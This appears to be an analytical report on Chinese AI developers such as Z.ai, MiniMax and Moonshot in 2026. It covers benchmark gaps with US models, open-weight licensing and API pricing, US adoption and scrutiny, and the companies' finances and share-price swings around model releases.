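Chinese companies' rankings depend a good deal on who released a model last. K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index in July. By early September, after releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, foreign models held the first six places and the best Chinese model, GLM-5.3, was seventh, according to 范 (2026) in *MiniMax靠什么实现AGI？*. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, and it entered the index in fourth place. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it outscored OpenAI's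 GPT-6 Astra, which was only seven weeks old.

Artificial Analysis also replaces the tests in its index from time to time, which can change a model's score greatly. Kimi K2.6 scored 54 in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (April 2026) and 43 in its *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (June 2026). The table shows a later change of tests.

| Model | October 2026 index (version 4.3.2) | Late 2026 index (version 5) |
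|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 59 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 47 |
| MiniMax M4 | – | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 44 | – |
| MiniMax M3 | – | 19 |

The October scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* and Schock's *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (2026). Artificial Analysis published the Fable 5.2 score in November. The other later scores come from IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) and 快科技's *开源AI第一 新版MiniMax M4.1已在路上* (2026).

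K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind Opus 5.5 on the old tests and is 12 behind on the new ones, which include harder science questions and programming tasks that involve a whole code repository. K3.1 Pro may have lost ground because Chinese companies have had little time to prepare for the new tests, or the old tests may have become too easy to show the difference. Either way, the October result made K3.1 Pro look closer to the frontier than it was.

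MiniMax M4 more than doubled M3's score and matched K3.1 Pro's. M4 and K3.1 Pro are both 18 points behind Fable 5.2. A reviewer noted that all 11 models ranked above M4 were closed.

All three models have scores on one of the new programming tests, FrontierCode-AA, where M4 got 33%, GLM-5.4 28% and K3.1 Pro 25%. But K3.1 Pro beat M4 on command-line tasks, 68% to 56%. The three companies' newest models seem close in ability, and which is best depends on the task.

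MiniMax acknowledges that M4 is still behind the leading closed models from abroad, according to *MiniMax unveils M4, claiming multimodal frontier-level AI built for constrained hardware* (Paul, 2026). Ryan Lee, the company's head of developer relations, expects the next version, M4.1, to narrow the gap with Opus 5.5 but won't promise that M4.1 will beat it.

Press estimates are harder to use. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. A percentage like this depends heavily on the test. K3.1 Pro was 5% below Opus 5.5 on the October index and 20% below it on the later one.

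The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates a gap of three to 12 months in a report that 虎嗅网 published in Chinese. That range includes almost every other estimate. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and the American crackdown on distillation could lead to a gap of up to nine months.

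### Objections to CAISI's tests

CAISI's estimates are valuable because it runs the same tests on both countries' models, but there are reasons to question them. One is that CAISI has described the PortBench test in a few sentences without releasing the tasks, so outsiders can't tell whether some of them are faulty or happen to suit American models.

Keeping the tasks secret prevents companies from training their models on them. V4 Pro also did much worse than the US models on ARC-AGI-2, whose unpublished puzzles belong to an independent foundation.

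CAISI is also part of the US Commerce Department, which enforces the export controls on chips. A government body that judges a rival country's products has a conflict of interest, but it is unclear which result the department would prefer. A wide gap would suggest that the controls work, and a narrow one would help justify stricter controls.

CAISI says it chose its tests for V4 Pro in advance, which makes it harder to pick tests that favour American models. It has also published findings favourable to Chinese companies. It said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released, and it found V4 Pro cheaper to run than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests.

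CAISI's test settings may also lower some models' scores. CAISI limits how many tokens a model can use on a task, which could hurt models that reason at length. GLM-5.2 wrote about 43,000 tokens per task on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1. CAISI also runs all models in a standard agent program from Inspect, the UK AISI's testing software, but a developer may have trained its model to work with different tools. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably for reasons like these.

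CAISI made some effort to be fair to Z.ai. It used the company's recommended settings and the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai seems to offer customers. For the mathematics tests it used a prompt from Z.ai, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI switched off the American models' external filters so that they would not lose points by refusing tasks, and it also ran GLM-5.2 without external filters.

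Better settings might have raised GLM-5.2's score by several points, as the mathematics prompt did, but they are unlikely to explain the whole 38-point difference on PortBench. The exact lag in months is much less certain, because a few points on several tests could move a Chinese model past one US release or behind another.

### Models that the public can't use

All these estimates compare release dates, but a company may have a model for months before releasing it. If US companies wait longer than Chinese ones, the real gap between the labs is larger than the public one.

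Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a lab's staff using a model before the public had one of similar ability. According to scaling01, Anthropic employees could use a version of it from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and released Fable 5, a model of similar ability, to the public on 9 June, so its staff were about three and a half months ahead of its ordinary customers.

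Chinese companies also have unreleased models, so only the difference in waiting times should be added to the public gap, not the whole three and a half months. If a Chinese company waits one month after finishing a model and Anthropic waits three and a half, a public gap of six months becomes a gap of eight and a half between the labs. The one-month figure is a guess, since Chinese companies don't publish when they finish training. But US labs probably do wait longer, and scaling01 thinks their more thorough safety testing alone could add a month.

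The blogger also estimated that, if the trend on Epoch's scale continued, a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a likely range of about nine to 14 months. Moonshot's trend was steeper and would reach that level in late December 2026. On Epoch's scale, the Chinese trend would never catch up with the American one, but on the Artificial Analysis index it would do so in late 2027. The blogger made these forecasts in July, before Artificial Analysis changed its tests and K3.1 Pro fell further behind Opus 5.5.

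## Free weights, low prices and where the revenue comes from

Z.ai (Zhipu), Moonshot and MiniMax let anyone download most of their models for free, and earn most of their money by running the same models for customers. In the summer of 2026 they charged far less per token than Anthropic, and many American developers switched to their models for at least some work. The price difference has since narrowed, and it is a poor guide to the total cost because some Chinese models use many more tokens to do the same job.

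### Why a company gives its model away

Few people who download a model as large as Kimi K3 can run it. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes, more than the memory of a server with eight H200 chips, so it needs at least two such servers, which cost over 6 million yuan each in China. Most users therefore pay someone to run K3 for them, and Moonshot is the obvious first choice.

Free weights also attract attention. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and drew so little interest that the company opened the weights of later models, according to the technology blog Interconnected. Hardly anyone in the US had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that its models were good and cheap.

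Other companies that host the model can reach customers Moonshot can't, such as businesses that will not send their data to a Chinese company but will use a Chinese model on an American server. Moonshot also lacks the chips to serve everyone, and had to pause new sign-ups after K3's launch. Earlier in the year, some business customers offered it tens of millions of dollars in spending commitments and prepayments to get priority (CnTechPost, *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch*, 2026).

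Moonshot charges by the token for access to its models and sells subscriptions to its apps for $19 to $199 a month. Its engineers also help companies such as Kingsoft Cloud install the models, according to the research firm Sacra.

Z.ai used to depend on such installations, which brought in 73.7% of its revenue in 2025. TMTPost reports that in the first half of 2026, 825 million of its 954 million yuan in revenue came from its online platform, mainly from API access. Growth rates in the same article imply that all other revenue fell from about 162 million to 129 million yuan in a year. MiniMax has also shifted from character apps to selling model access. Its platform and business services grew from 30.3% of revenue to 63.4%.

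### What the licences require

Z.ai publishes its GLM models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. The American company Cloudflare sells access to GLM-5.3 for $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, almost the same as Z.ai's own rates. The licence doesn't require Cloudflare to pay Z.ai anything.

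Moonshot started with similar terms. Its licence for Kimi K2 added one condition to the MIT text, requiring products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2". K3's licence keeps this rule with the new name and adds a stricter one for companies that sell access to language models. If such a company and its affiliates have earned more than $20 million in any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

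The limit applies to a company's whole revenue, so almost every cloud provider exceeds it. Companies can still use K3 internally for free. The rule on separate agreements also exempts products that use K3 only inside particular features, such as a legal research tool.

The licence doesn't include a price. The widely repeated figure of 30% comes from Reuters' *Exclusive-China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (August 2026). Unnamed sources said Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the three American companies' revenue from K3. The talks were at an early stage, and the two sides had not settled how to divide the revenue or how Moonshot would check the number of tokens sold. Some smaller hosts had already signed agreements.

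At K3's list price of $15 per million output tokens, a 30% share would earn Moonshot $4.50. Z.ai charges slightly less than that for a million output tokens from GLM-5.2, and it has to pay for the computing out of what it charges. Licensing could therefore be very profitable for Moonshot if large hosts accept its terms.

Competition among hosts may reduce the amount. When the weights came out on 27 July, the marketplace OpenRouter listed seven providers, most of them charging Moonshot's own price (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). By 5 October, ModelIndex.ai's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 providers, with output prices starting at $9. The cheaper offers are not always equivalent, and one host that undercut Moonshot took nearly a minute to start answering.

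### Prices in July 2026

Suppose a software company's agents write 200 million tokens a month, or about 150 million words. At the July 2026 rates that Gordon lists, the output would cost:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Monthly cost | Fable's price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | $50.00 | $10,000 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $3,000 | 3.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $880 | 11 |
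| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.87 | $174 | 57 |

Part of the price difference reflects quality. K3 was close to Fable on some rankings, but GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were clearly weaker. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, makes a fairer comparison between Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index in January 2026. A million tokens, three-quarters of them input, cost $1.20 from Moonshot and about four times as much, $4.81, from OpenAI.

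Cheap electricity partly explains the low prices. Three Chinese provinces have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half, according to Luong. Luong also argues that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, which pushes prices down, and that the government subsidises some of their purchases of model access. Gordon adds that Chinese companies accept lower profits to win market share. Companies that only host an open model can also charge less because they have no development costs to recover.

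### Cost per finished task

Customers care about finished work, and a model with a low price per token can be expensive if it writes a lot or often fails. A simple formula, leaving out the cost of input, is:

cost per finished task = (tokens per attempt × price per token) ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens for both GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2. On the Artificial Analysis tests, GLM-5.1 generated about 26,000 tokens per task and GLM-5.2 about 43,000. The output for one task therefore cost about 11 cents with GLM-5.1 and 19 cents with GLM-5.2, a rise of 65%. GLM-5.2 solves more tasks, which makes up for some of the increase.

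K3 also uses a lot of tokens because it reasons at length before every answer. *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), by the billing software company Solvimon, cites measurements Artificial Analysis made at K3's launch, which found that comparable tasks cost 50% to 70% more on K3 than on GPT-5.6, although their token prices were similar.

Per-token prices can also make American models look cheaper than they are. According to Solvimon, Claude models since Opus 4.7 split the same text into about 30% more tokens than earlier ones did, so a customer who switches to a newer model at the same price per token pays about 30% more for the same text.

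If a cheap model succeeds half the time, the customer pays for two attempts per finished task on average, which may still be a bargain. But someone has to notice the failed attempts, and ten minutes of a programmer's time costs more than many tokens. This is a good reason to use cheap models for routine work that software can check automatically.

### How prices changed by late 2026

By November 2026 Moonshot's best model cost the same per token as some American models. Most of the prices below come from Solvimon and date from 25 November. The GLM prices come from *glm-5.3 and glm-5.3-flash Are Live* (2026), a September notice from the reseller APIYI.

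| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.66 (peak $1.32) | $1.98 (peak $3.96) |
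| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.15 | $0.50 |

American companies lowered their prices after K3 came out. Anthropic cancelled a planned increase for Sonnet 5 in August and priced Opus 5.5 20% below Opus 5 in September. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol with an input price 60% below that of GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 may have influenced these decisions, but OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other, and models of a given ability get cheaper to run every year.

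Some Chinese prices rose over the same months. DeepSeek now charges more than twice its July price for V4 Pro's output off-peak, and more than four times that price at peak hours. Fable's output cost 57 times as much as V4 Pro's in July. By November it cost 20 times V4 Pro's off-peak price and ten times its peak price.

Moonshot is also withdrawing its cheaper models. It plans to retire the whole K2 series by the end of December 2026, according to Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing*. K2.6 customers, who pay $4 per million output tokens, will have to pay $10 for K3.1 Pro or find another host. Open weights help them because other companies can keep running K2.6 as long as enough people want it.

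For agents, the price of repeated text can matter more than either column in the table, because agents send the same files again and again. Companies charge less for text they have already processed and stored in a cache. Cached text costs $0.20 per million tokens on K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same price.

Suppose an agent reads 2 million cached tokens and 100,000 new ones during a task, and writes 50,000. The task costs $1.10 on K3.1 Pro and $3.20 on Fable 5.2, not counting charges for storing text in the cache. Fable is 2.9 times as expensive for this task, although its list prices are four times as high. If K3.1 Pro needed 60% more tokens of every kind, its cost would rise to $1.76, and Fable would be only 1.8 times as expensive.

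### How many people use the models

The most quoted evidence of American demand comes from OpenRouter. Chinese models accounted for 57% of the tokens that US firms used there in one week of July 2026, according to Gordon. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places by weekly tokens site-wide just after K3's launch.

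OpenRouter is a poor sample of the market. Its customers are mostly developers who want to switch easily between models, so they probably care more about price than other buyers. Its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic or through a large cloud provider, as well as everyone who uses the ChatGPT or Claude apps. The figures also include free trials, such as MiniMax's Space Bunny.

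A share of tokens is also different from a share of spending. If the American models on OpenRouter cost five times as much per token on average, the Chinese models' 57% share of tokens would be only 21% of spending. The July figure is good evidence that price-conscious American developers use Chinese models heavily, but it doesn't show that most American companies do.

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote in June that the company had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM models. The delivery company DoorDash gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, according to Fortune (2026). This fits an investor's suggestion to Axios that open models might eventually handle 95% of companies' requests and leave the hardest 5% to OpenAI or Anthropic. That 5% could still be worth a lot of money, because customers will pay ten times the price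 for that work.

Other American companies have built their own products on Kimi. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, based its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 but did not mention this at launch. After users found out, a co-founder admitted that leaving out Kimi's name had been "a miss", according to *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (Gordon, 2026). Cognition used K3 as the basis for a model in Devin, its programming agent. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, worked with the hosting company Fireworks AI to train K3 further on legal work and called the result Tenet.

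Thinking Machines, an American start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, used the Chinese model K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. This is distillation, but it is much less contentious than collecting answers from Claude because K2.5 has an open licence.

These products are strong evidence of quality, because their makers could have chosen other open models and had their own reputations at stake. But they don't necessarily bring Moonshot much money, since a company that retrains the weights and runs them on an American server may never buy a token from Moonshot.

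### Questions from Congress

Starting in April 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security pressed DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, about their use of Kimi. Congress has also questioned Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. Airbnb told Fortune that it used only "a limited number" of Chinese models, all of them open and run by approved American providers.

Airbnb's answer addresses one of the main concerns, since a model on an American company's server doesn't have to send customers' data to China. The model itself could still have flaws, and cheap Chinese models could still take business from American developers. Lawmakers are also considering more support for American open models, which would give companies such as Airbnb an alternative.

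K3's licence could make it easier for the government to restrict the model. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited by Interconnected, has argued that courts might treat a free download as an exempt transfer of information. But a host that signs a revenue-sharing contract with Moonshot is clearly doing business with a Chinese company. The Commerce Department could use its power to block transactions with foreign adversaries, or the government could put Moonshot on a sanctions list. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might add the company to a trade blacklist.

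Moonshot puts its American distribution at more risk by trying to earn money from American hosts. Z.ai avoids this problem by not charging hosts, although it is already on the Entity List.

### The June 2026 access cut-off

In June 2026, the US government briefly barred foreign nationals and some users in other countries from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 a few days later and used the timing to argue on social media that powerful AI "should not belong to only a few people" and that a handful of rules should not be able to take it away at any moment.

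Z.ai makes this argument mainly to governments that want to run models on their own machines, under their own control. George Chen of Asia Group told Gordon that the restriction had "really backfired", because countries such as Singapore and India could no longer be sure of keeping access to American models.

The argument is sound for weights that a government has already downloaded, because neither Washington nor Beijing can withdraw them. It is weaker for everything else Z.ai sells. A customer of its online service still depends on a foreign company, and a government with the weights of GLM-5.2 has no guarantee that Z.ai will publish its next model.

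There is also little evidence yet that the cut-off increased sales. Z.ai's accounts for the first half of 2026 cover only about two weeks after the cut-off, and revenue outside the online platform fell during that half-year. Governments often take many months to buy software, so an effect might not appear until 2027.

### The price war in China

Z.ai began 2026 by raising prices. According to its price list, *Pricing*, the company charges $2.20 per million output tokens for GLM-4.7, $3.20 for GLM-5 and $4.40 for GLM-5.1, so the price doubled in less than four months. TMTPost reports that Z.ai raised API prices by 83% in the first quarter and use still grew by 400%. Z.ai was short of chips at the time, so it could raise prices without worrying much about losing customers.

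By the end of August, Z.ai's customers were using more than 40 times as many tokens as in January, at about twice the average price. These figures cover several generations of models, so use of any one model didn't necessarily grow 40-fold after its price doubled. But they suggest that many programmers cared more about having a better model than about saving a few dollars per million tokens.

In late August the competition moved to small, fast models. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3-Flash at about a tenth of GLM-5.3's price and said it was better than GLM-5.2. Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Flash the same day, and Tencent and DeepSeek followed with similar models within about two weeks. All four companies wanted the large volume of routine programming and office work that doesn't need a flagship model.

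DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September at 4 yuan ($0.60) per million output tokens, or twice that at peak hours. The company said the model outperformed the larger V4 Pro. It also planned to redirect V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash from 14 September, but cancelled the plan before it took effect, according to Yotta Labs (2026).

DeepSeek had raised some prices before it launched V4.1 Flash, which TMTPost describes as another price cut. An earlier DeepSeek page lists V4 Flash at $0.0028 per million cached tokens. By early September the off-peak price was $0.007, according to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, and V4.1 Flash cut it to $0.003. Output, at $0.60, still costs about twice the $0.28 that DeepSeek originally charged for V4 Flash. Customers get a better model for the money, but the price war has not lowered every price.

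Cheaper models can reduce Z.ai's revenue even if it keeps all its customers. If half of the output tokens it sells moved from GLM-5.3 to GLM-5.3-Flash, the average price would fall from $4.40 to $2.45, and Z.ai would have to sell about 80% more tokens to earn the same revenue.

Customers can also leave easily. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Alibaba all accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a developer can switch suppliers by changing an API key and a web address and repeating some tests. This matters particularly to Z.ai, which gets at least 31% of its annualised revenue from two customers, according to an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies.

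### Whether anyone earns a margin

In the first half of 2026, MiniMax had a gross margin of 17.9%, meaning that about $18 of every $100 in revenue was left after the direct costs of providing its services. This fell far short of covering research, staff and marketing, and the company's adjusted loss was two and a half times its revenue.

Z.ai has probably improved its margin on each token. It reported that its serving costs had fallen 80% since the start of the year and its average price had doubled. If both figures are right, the ratio of a token's price to its cost is about ten times what it was in January. But both figures come from the company, and the new Flash model had been on sale for only a few days when Z.ai calculated the average price. Z.ai's loss in the first half of the year was still more than twice its revenue.

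Z.ai's sales are growing fast. The company put its annualised revenue for August, which is that month's sales multiplied by 12, at about $1.6 billion. That implies sales of about $133 million in August, nearly as much as in the whole first half of the year. MiniMax reported over $800 million by the same measure. A single month is an unreliable basis for an annual figure, especially just before a round of price cuts.

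Moonshot and DeepSeek don't publish accounts, so their margins are unknown. Alibaba and Tencent can afford to sell tokens at little or no profit, because a customer who comes for a cheap model may also rent servers from them. Z.ai and MiniMax have much less to sell besides tokens, so they need their serving costs to fall faster than their prices.

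## Investors, stock listings and the reward for each release

Z.ai (Zhipu), MiniMax and Moonshot spend far more than they earn, and investors cover the difference. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Moonshot hopes to follow in early 2027. Their valuations can move by a third or more within days of a model launch, whether their own or a rival's. This gives them a strong reason to release quickly, but Z.ai and MiniMax have released models at about the same pace since listing as before.

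### Venture capital and city money

In 2023 and 2024 the start-ups raised most of their money from venture funds and China's big internet companies. Z.ai raised 2.5 billion yuan (about $350 million) in 2023, partly from Alibaba and Tencent. In May 2024 the Saudi fund Prosperity7 joined a $400 million round that valued Z.ai at about $3 billion. Alibaba led Moonshot's $1 billion round in February 2024 and, a month later, a $600 million round that valued MiniMax at $2.5 billion.

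Besides a possible profit, these stakes bring Alibaba business, because the start-ups spend part of the money they raise on its cloud services. If one of them outdoes Alibaba's own Qwen models, Alibaba still owns part of that company. Alibaba is also a small customer of MiniMax, which set a limit of about $650,000 on its 2026 sales to Alibaba in its prospectus and later revised it.

City governments became important investors in Z.ai in March 2025, soon after DeepSeek's success. State-owned funds in Hangzhou invested more than 1 billion yuan, and state investors in Zhuhai and Chengdu added 500 million and 300 million. Two months later Z.ai won a contract worth 61 million yuan for city projects in Hangzhou, equal to about 8% of its revenue that year. City governments that invest in a start-up usually want local jobs and a supplier as well as a return, so they probably care less than stock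 traders about when the next model is released.

Moonshot has state money too. It raised over $2 billion in May 2026 from backers including Meituan and the state-owned phone company China Mobile, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

### The January 2026 listings

Z.ai lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, about 12 times its revenue of 191 million. Caixin reported that start-ups were turning to the stock market that winter to pay for computing and staff. Wang Lixing, who runs the investment bank China Renaissance, told the magazine that speculation about large models had driven the early valuations and that investors now cared more about practical uses.

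Z.ai listed on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax on 9 January. Z.ai sold shares at HK$116.20 each and raised about HK$4.3 billion ($560 million), while MiniMax raised about HK$4.8 billion ($620 million). Many early investors had agreed not to sell until July, a common condition called a lock-up. This left fewer shares to trade, so a few eager buyers could push the price up a long way.

Z.ai's market value at times passed HK$1 trillion, or $127.6 billion, Gordon reports, which put it level with the carmaker BYD and with Starbucks. Its revenue in 2025 was about $106 million:

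$127.6 billion ÷ $106 million ≈ 1,200

At that price, Z.ai was valued at 1,200 times its 2025 revenue. Investors were clearly paying for growth, and by August 2026 its annualised revenue had grown to about $1.6 billion. The same valuation is 80 times that figure.

The company's market value passed HK$1 trillion and probably peaked higher. Google's stock page gives HK$2,980 as the highest share price in the past year, more than 25 times the offer price.

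### Losses, real and on paper

MiniMax reported a loss of $1.87 billion for 2025, on revenue of $79 million. Most of the loss came from an accounting change in the value of its preferred shares.

Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which they can later exchange for ordinary ones and can sometimes make the company buy back. Because of these rights, the company may have to record the shares as a debt and revalue it regularly. If a fund pays $100 million for preferred shares and they triple in value, the company records $200 million of extra debt and a $200 million loss, although it hasn't spent anything. A start-up can therefore report very large losses because its valuation has risen. When it lists, the preferred shares normally become ordinary shares and the debt disappears.

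At the end of 2025, MiniMax's debts on paper exceeded its $1.09 billion of assets by $2.65 billion. It listed nine days later.

Companies also publish an adjusted loss. MiniMax's leaves out these revaluations, share-based pay and the cost of listing. Growth rates reported by TMTPost imply an adjusted loss of about $139 million for the first half of 2025. Even if the second-half loss were twice that, the full-year total would be about $420 million, less than a quarter of the reported loss.

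The figures for the first half of 2026 come mainly from Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). In the table, Z.ai's results are converted from yuan at the company's own exchange rate, and the brackets show the change from a year earlier.

| First half of 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
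|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million (+400%) | $117 million (+283%) |
| Gross profit | $37 million (+164%) | $21 million (+465%) |
| Research and development | $317 million (+34%) | $297 million (+138%) |
| Reported loss | $308 million (−12%) | $358 million (−11%) |
| Adjusted loss | $292 million (+12%) | $293 million (+111%) |

Both companies' reported losses shrank while their adjusted losses grew. At Z.ai, the items excluded from the adjusted loss fell from 606 million yuan to 108 million, a larger drop than the improvement in the reported loss. The adjusted figure is the better guide to how the business is doing, though it slightly understates both companies' losses because it excludes the cost to other shareholders of paying staff in shares.

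MiniMax's research spending rose by about $172 million, while its revenue rose by $86 million. After the direct costs of serving customers, only $17 million of the additional revenue was left to pay for research. TMTPost sees a hopeful sign in revenue growing faster than research spending, but that is true only in percentage terms.

Z.ai's gross margin also fell, from 50% to 26%, as the company moved from installing models for customers to selling access online. It lost 4.72 billion yuan ($683 million) in all of 2025, 60% more than in 2024, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026).

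At this rate, Z.ai's listing raised enough to cover roughly one year of adjusted losses. MiniMax is better placed, because its assets at the end of 2025 and the money from its listing totaled about $1.7 billion, enough to cover nearly three years of adjusted losses, though some of those assets were surely not cash. Unless their losses shrink, both companies will have to raise more money from investors before long, so they can't ignore their share prices.

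### Moonshot's private rounds

Moonshot has no share price yet, so its valuation comes from negotiations with investors. Within days of launching Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the company asked its shareholders to approve a Hong Kong listing, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). It was already completing a funding round that valued it at $30 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (Jiang, 2026), or $31.5 billion, according to *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026).

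By 5 August Moonshot had opened another round at a $50 billion valuation, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026). Its valuation had risen by about 60% in two weeks. K3 is the obvious explanation, though a company close to listing can often seek a higher valuation anyway.

Moonshot's annualised revenue reached $300 million in June, up from $200 million in April. Its $50 billion valuation was 167 times the June figure. In early September Z.ai was worth $66 billion, about 41 times its annualised revenue for August. Moonshot's sales probably grew after K3, so the true difference between the two multiples would have been smaller. Even so, private investors were paying a high price for a company that doesn't publish accounts.

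Moonshot filed confidentially for its listing in early September and wants to raise $3 billion. It first had to replace its overseas holding company with a Chinese one to satisfy regulators (The Information, *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*). *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) gives the first quarter of 2027 as the target for the listing.

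StepFun is also preparing a Hong Kong listing, at a valuation of up to $12 billion. Z.ai and MiniMax both plan to sell shares in mainland China, with Z.ai choosing Shanghai. TMTPost argues that investors paid so much for Z.ai partly because Hong Kong had hardly any other pure model companies to invest in. More listings would give the companies more money but end that scarcity.

### How share prices react to releases

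The table lists some of the largest share-price moves in 2026. Most come from market reports and headlines in the business daily 每日经济新闻, including *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026) and *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%* (2026). Many are intraday moves, which were often smaller by the close.

| Date | Event | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | GLM-5.2 comes out around this date | up as much as 48% | – |
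| 17 July | Day after Kimi K3 | down over 16% | – |
| 10 September | DeepSeek launches V4.1 Flash and cuts prices | down 10% | down 9% |
| 26 October | First trading day after Kimi K3.1 Pro | down | down over 10% |
| 24 November | Day after GLM-5.4 | up 15%, then down 3% | down 1% |
| 27 November | No new main model | up 20% | up 18% |
| 4 December | Morning after MiniMax M4 | up as much as 20% | up as much as 48% |

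Investors reacted most strongly to K3. Z.ai's shares had risen by over 1,100% since the listing, but Gordon reports that they fell 40% in two days. 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型概念股走强 智谱涨超8%* (2026) records the first day's drop. A better rival model meant that Z.ai might sell less and have to charge less. On 21 July the shares rose by nearly 30%, which would have left them about 22% below their level before K3.

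Analysts also lowered the multiples they used to value the companies. After K3's release, JPMorgan cut its long-term valuation multiple for Z.ai and MiniMax from 30 to 20, TMTPost reports. In September the investment bank Jefferies raised its forecasts of Z.ai's revenue for 2026 to 2029 by between 37% and 119%, but lowered its target share price. It now valued Z.ai's online business at 30 times annualised revenue, down from 50. At the lower multiple, that business would need 67% more revenue to have the same value.

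A company's shares can rise when a rival launches a model. Z.ai rose with MiniMax on 4 December, probably because M4 eased worries about access to chips. 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026) mentions investors' concern that Chinese model companies were short of computing power. MiniMax said M4 produced three times as many tokens per chip on Huawei's Ascend 950DT as Kimi K3.1 did on Nvidia's far more powerful GB300, according to 中国基金报's *逆市拉升，MiniMax一度涨超45%* (2026).

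This comparison comes from the company and involves two different models, so it reflects the efficiency of M4's design more than the quality of the chip. 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026) also reports that MiniMax did not train M4 on Chinese chips.

MiniMax's shares rose about 20% on the afternoon of 3 December because of speculation on social media about a new model. The company released M4 late that night, as 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI丨MiniMax推新模型M4 算力約束下充分利用國產晶片*. The gain went above 45% before falling to about 34% by late the next morning.

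### Moves without a release

Other large share-price moves had little to do with new models. On 2 July, shares in both MiniMax and Z.ai were falling because their lock-ups would end the following week, allowing about HK$100 billion of shares to be sold. MiniMax was at its lowest in more than three months, and Z.ai's market value had dropped below HK$800 billion, according to a headline in 第一财经's *智谱、MINIMAX双双涨超20%* (2026).

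K3 was still two weeks away. In mid-July, Z.ai's shares were up just over 1,100% from their offer price, which puts them at around HK$1,400, about half their peak. That fall probably came before K3 appeared, and the end of the lock-up likely caused at least part of it.

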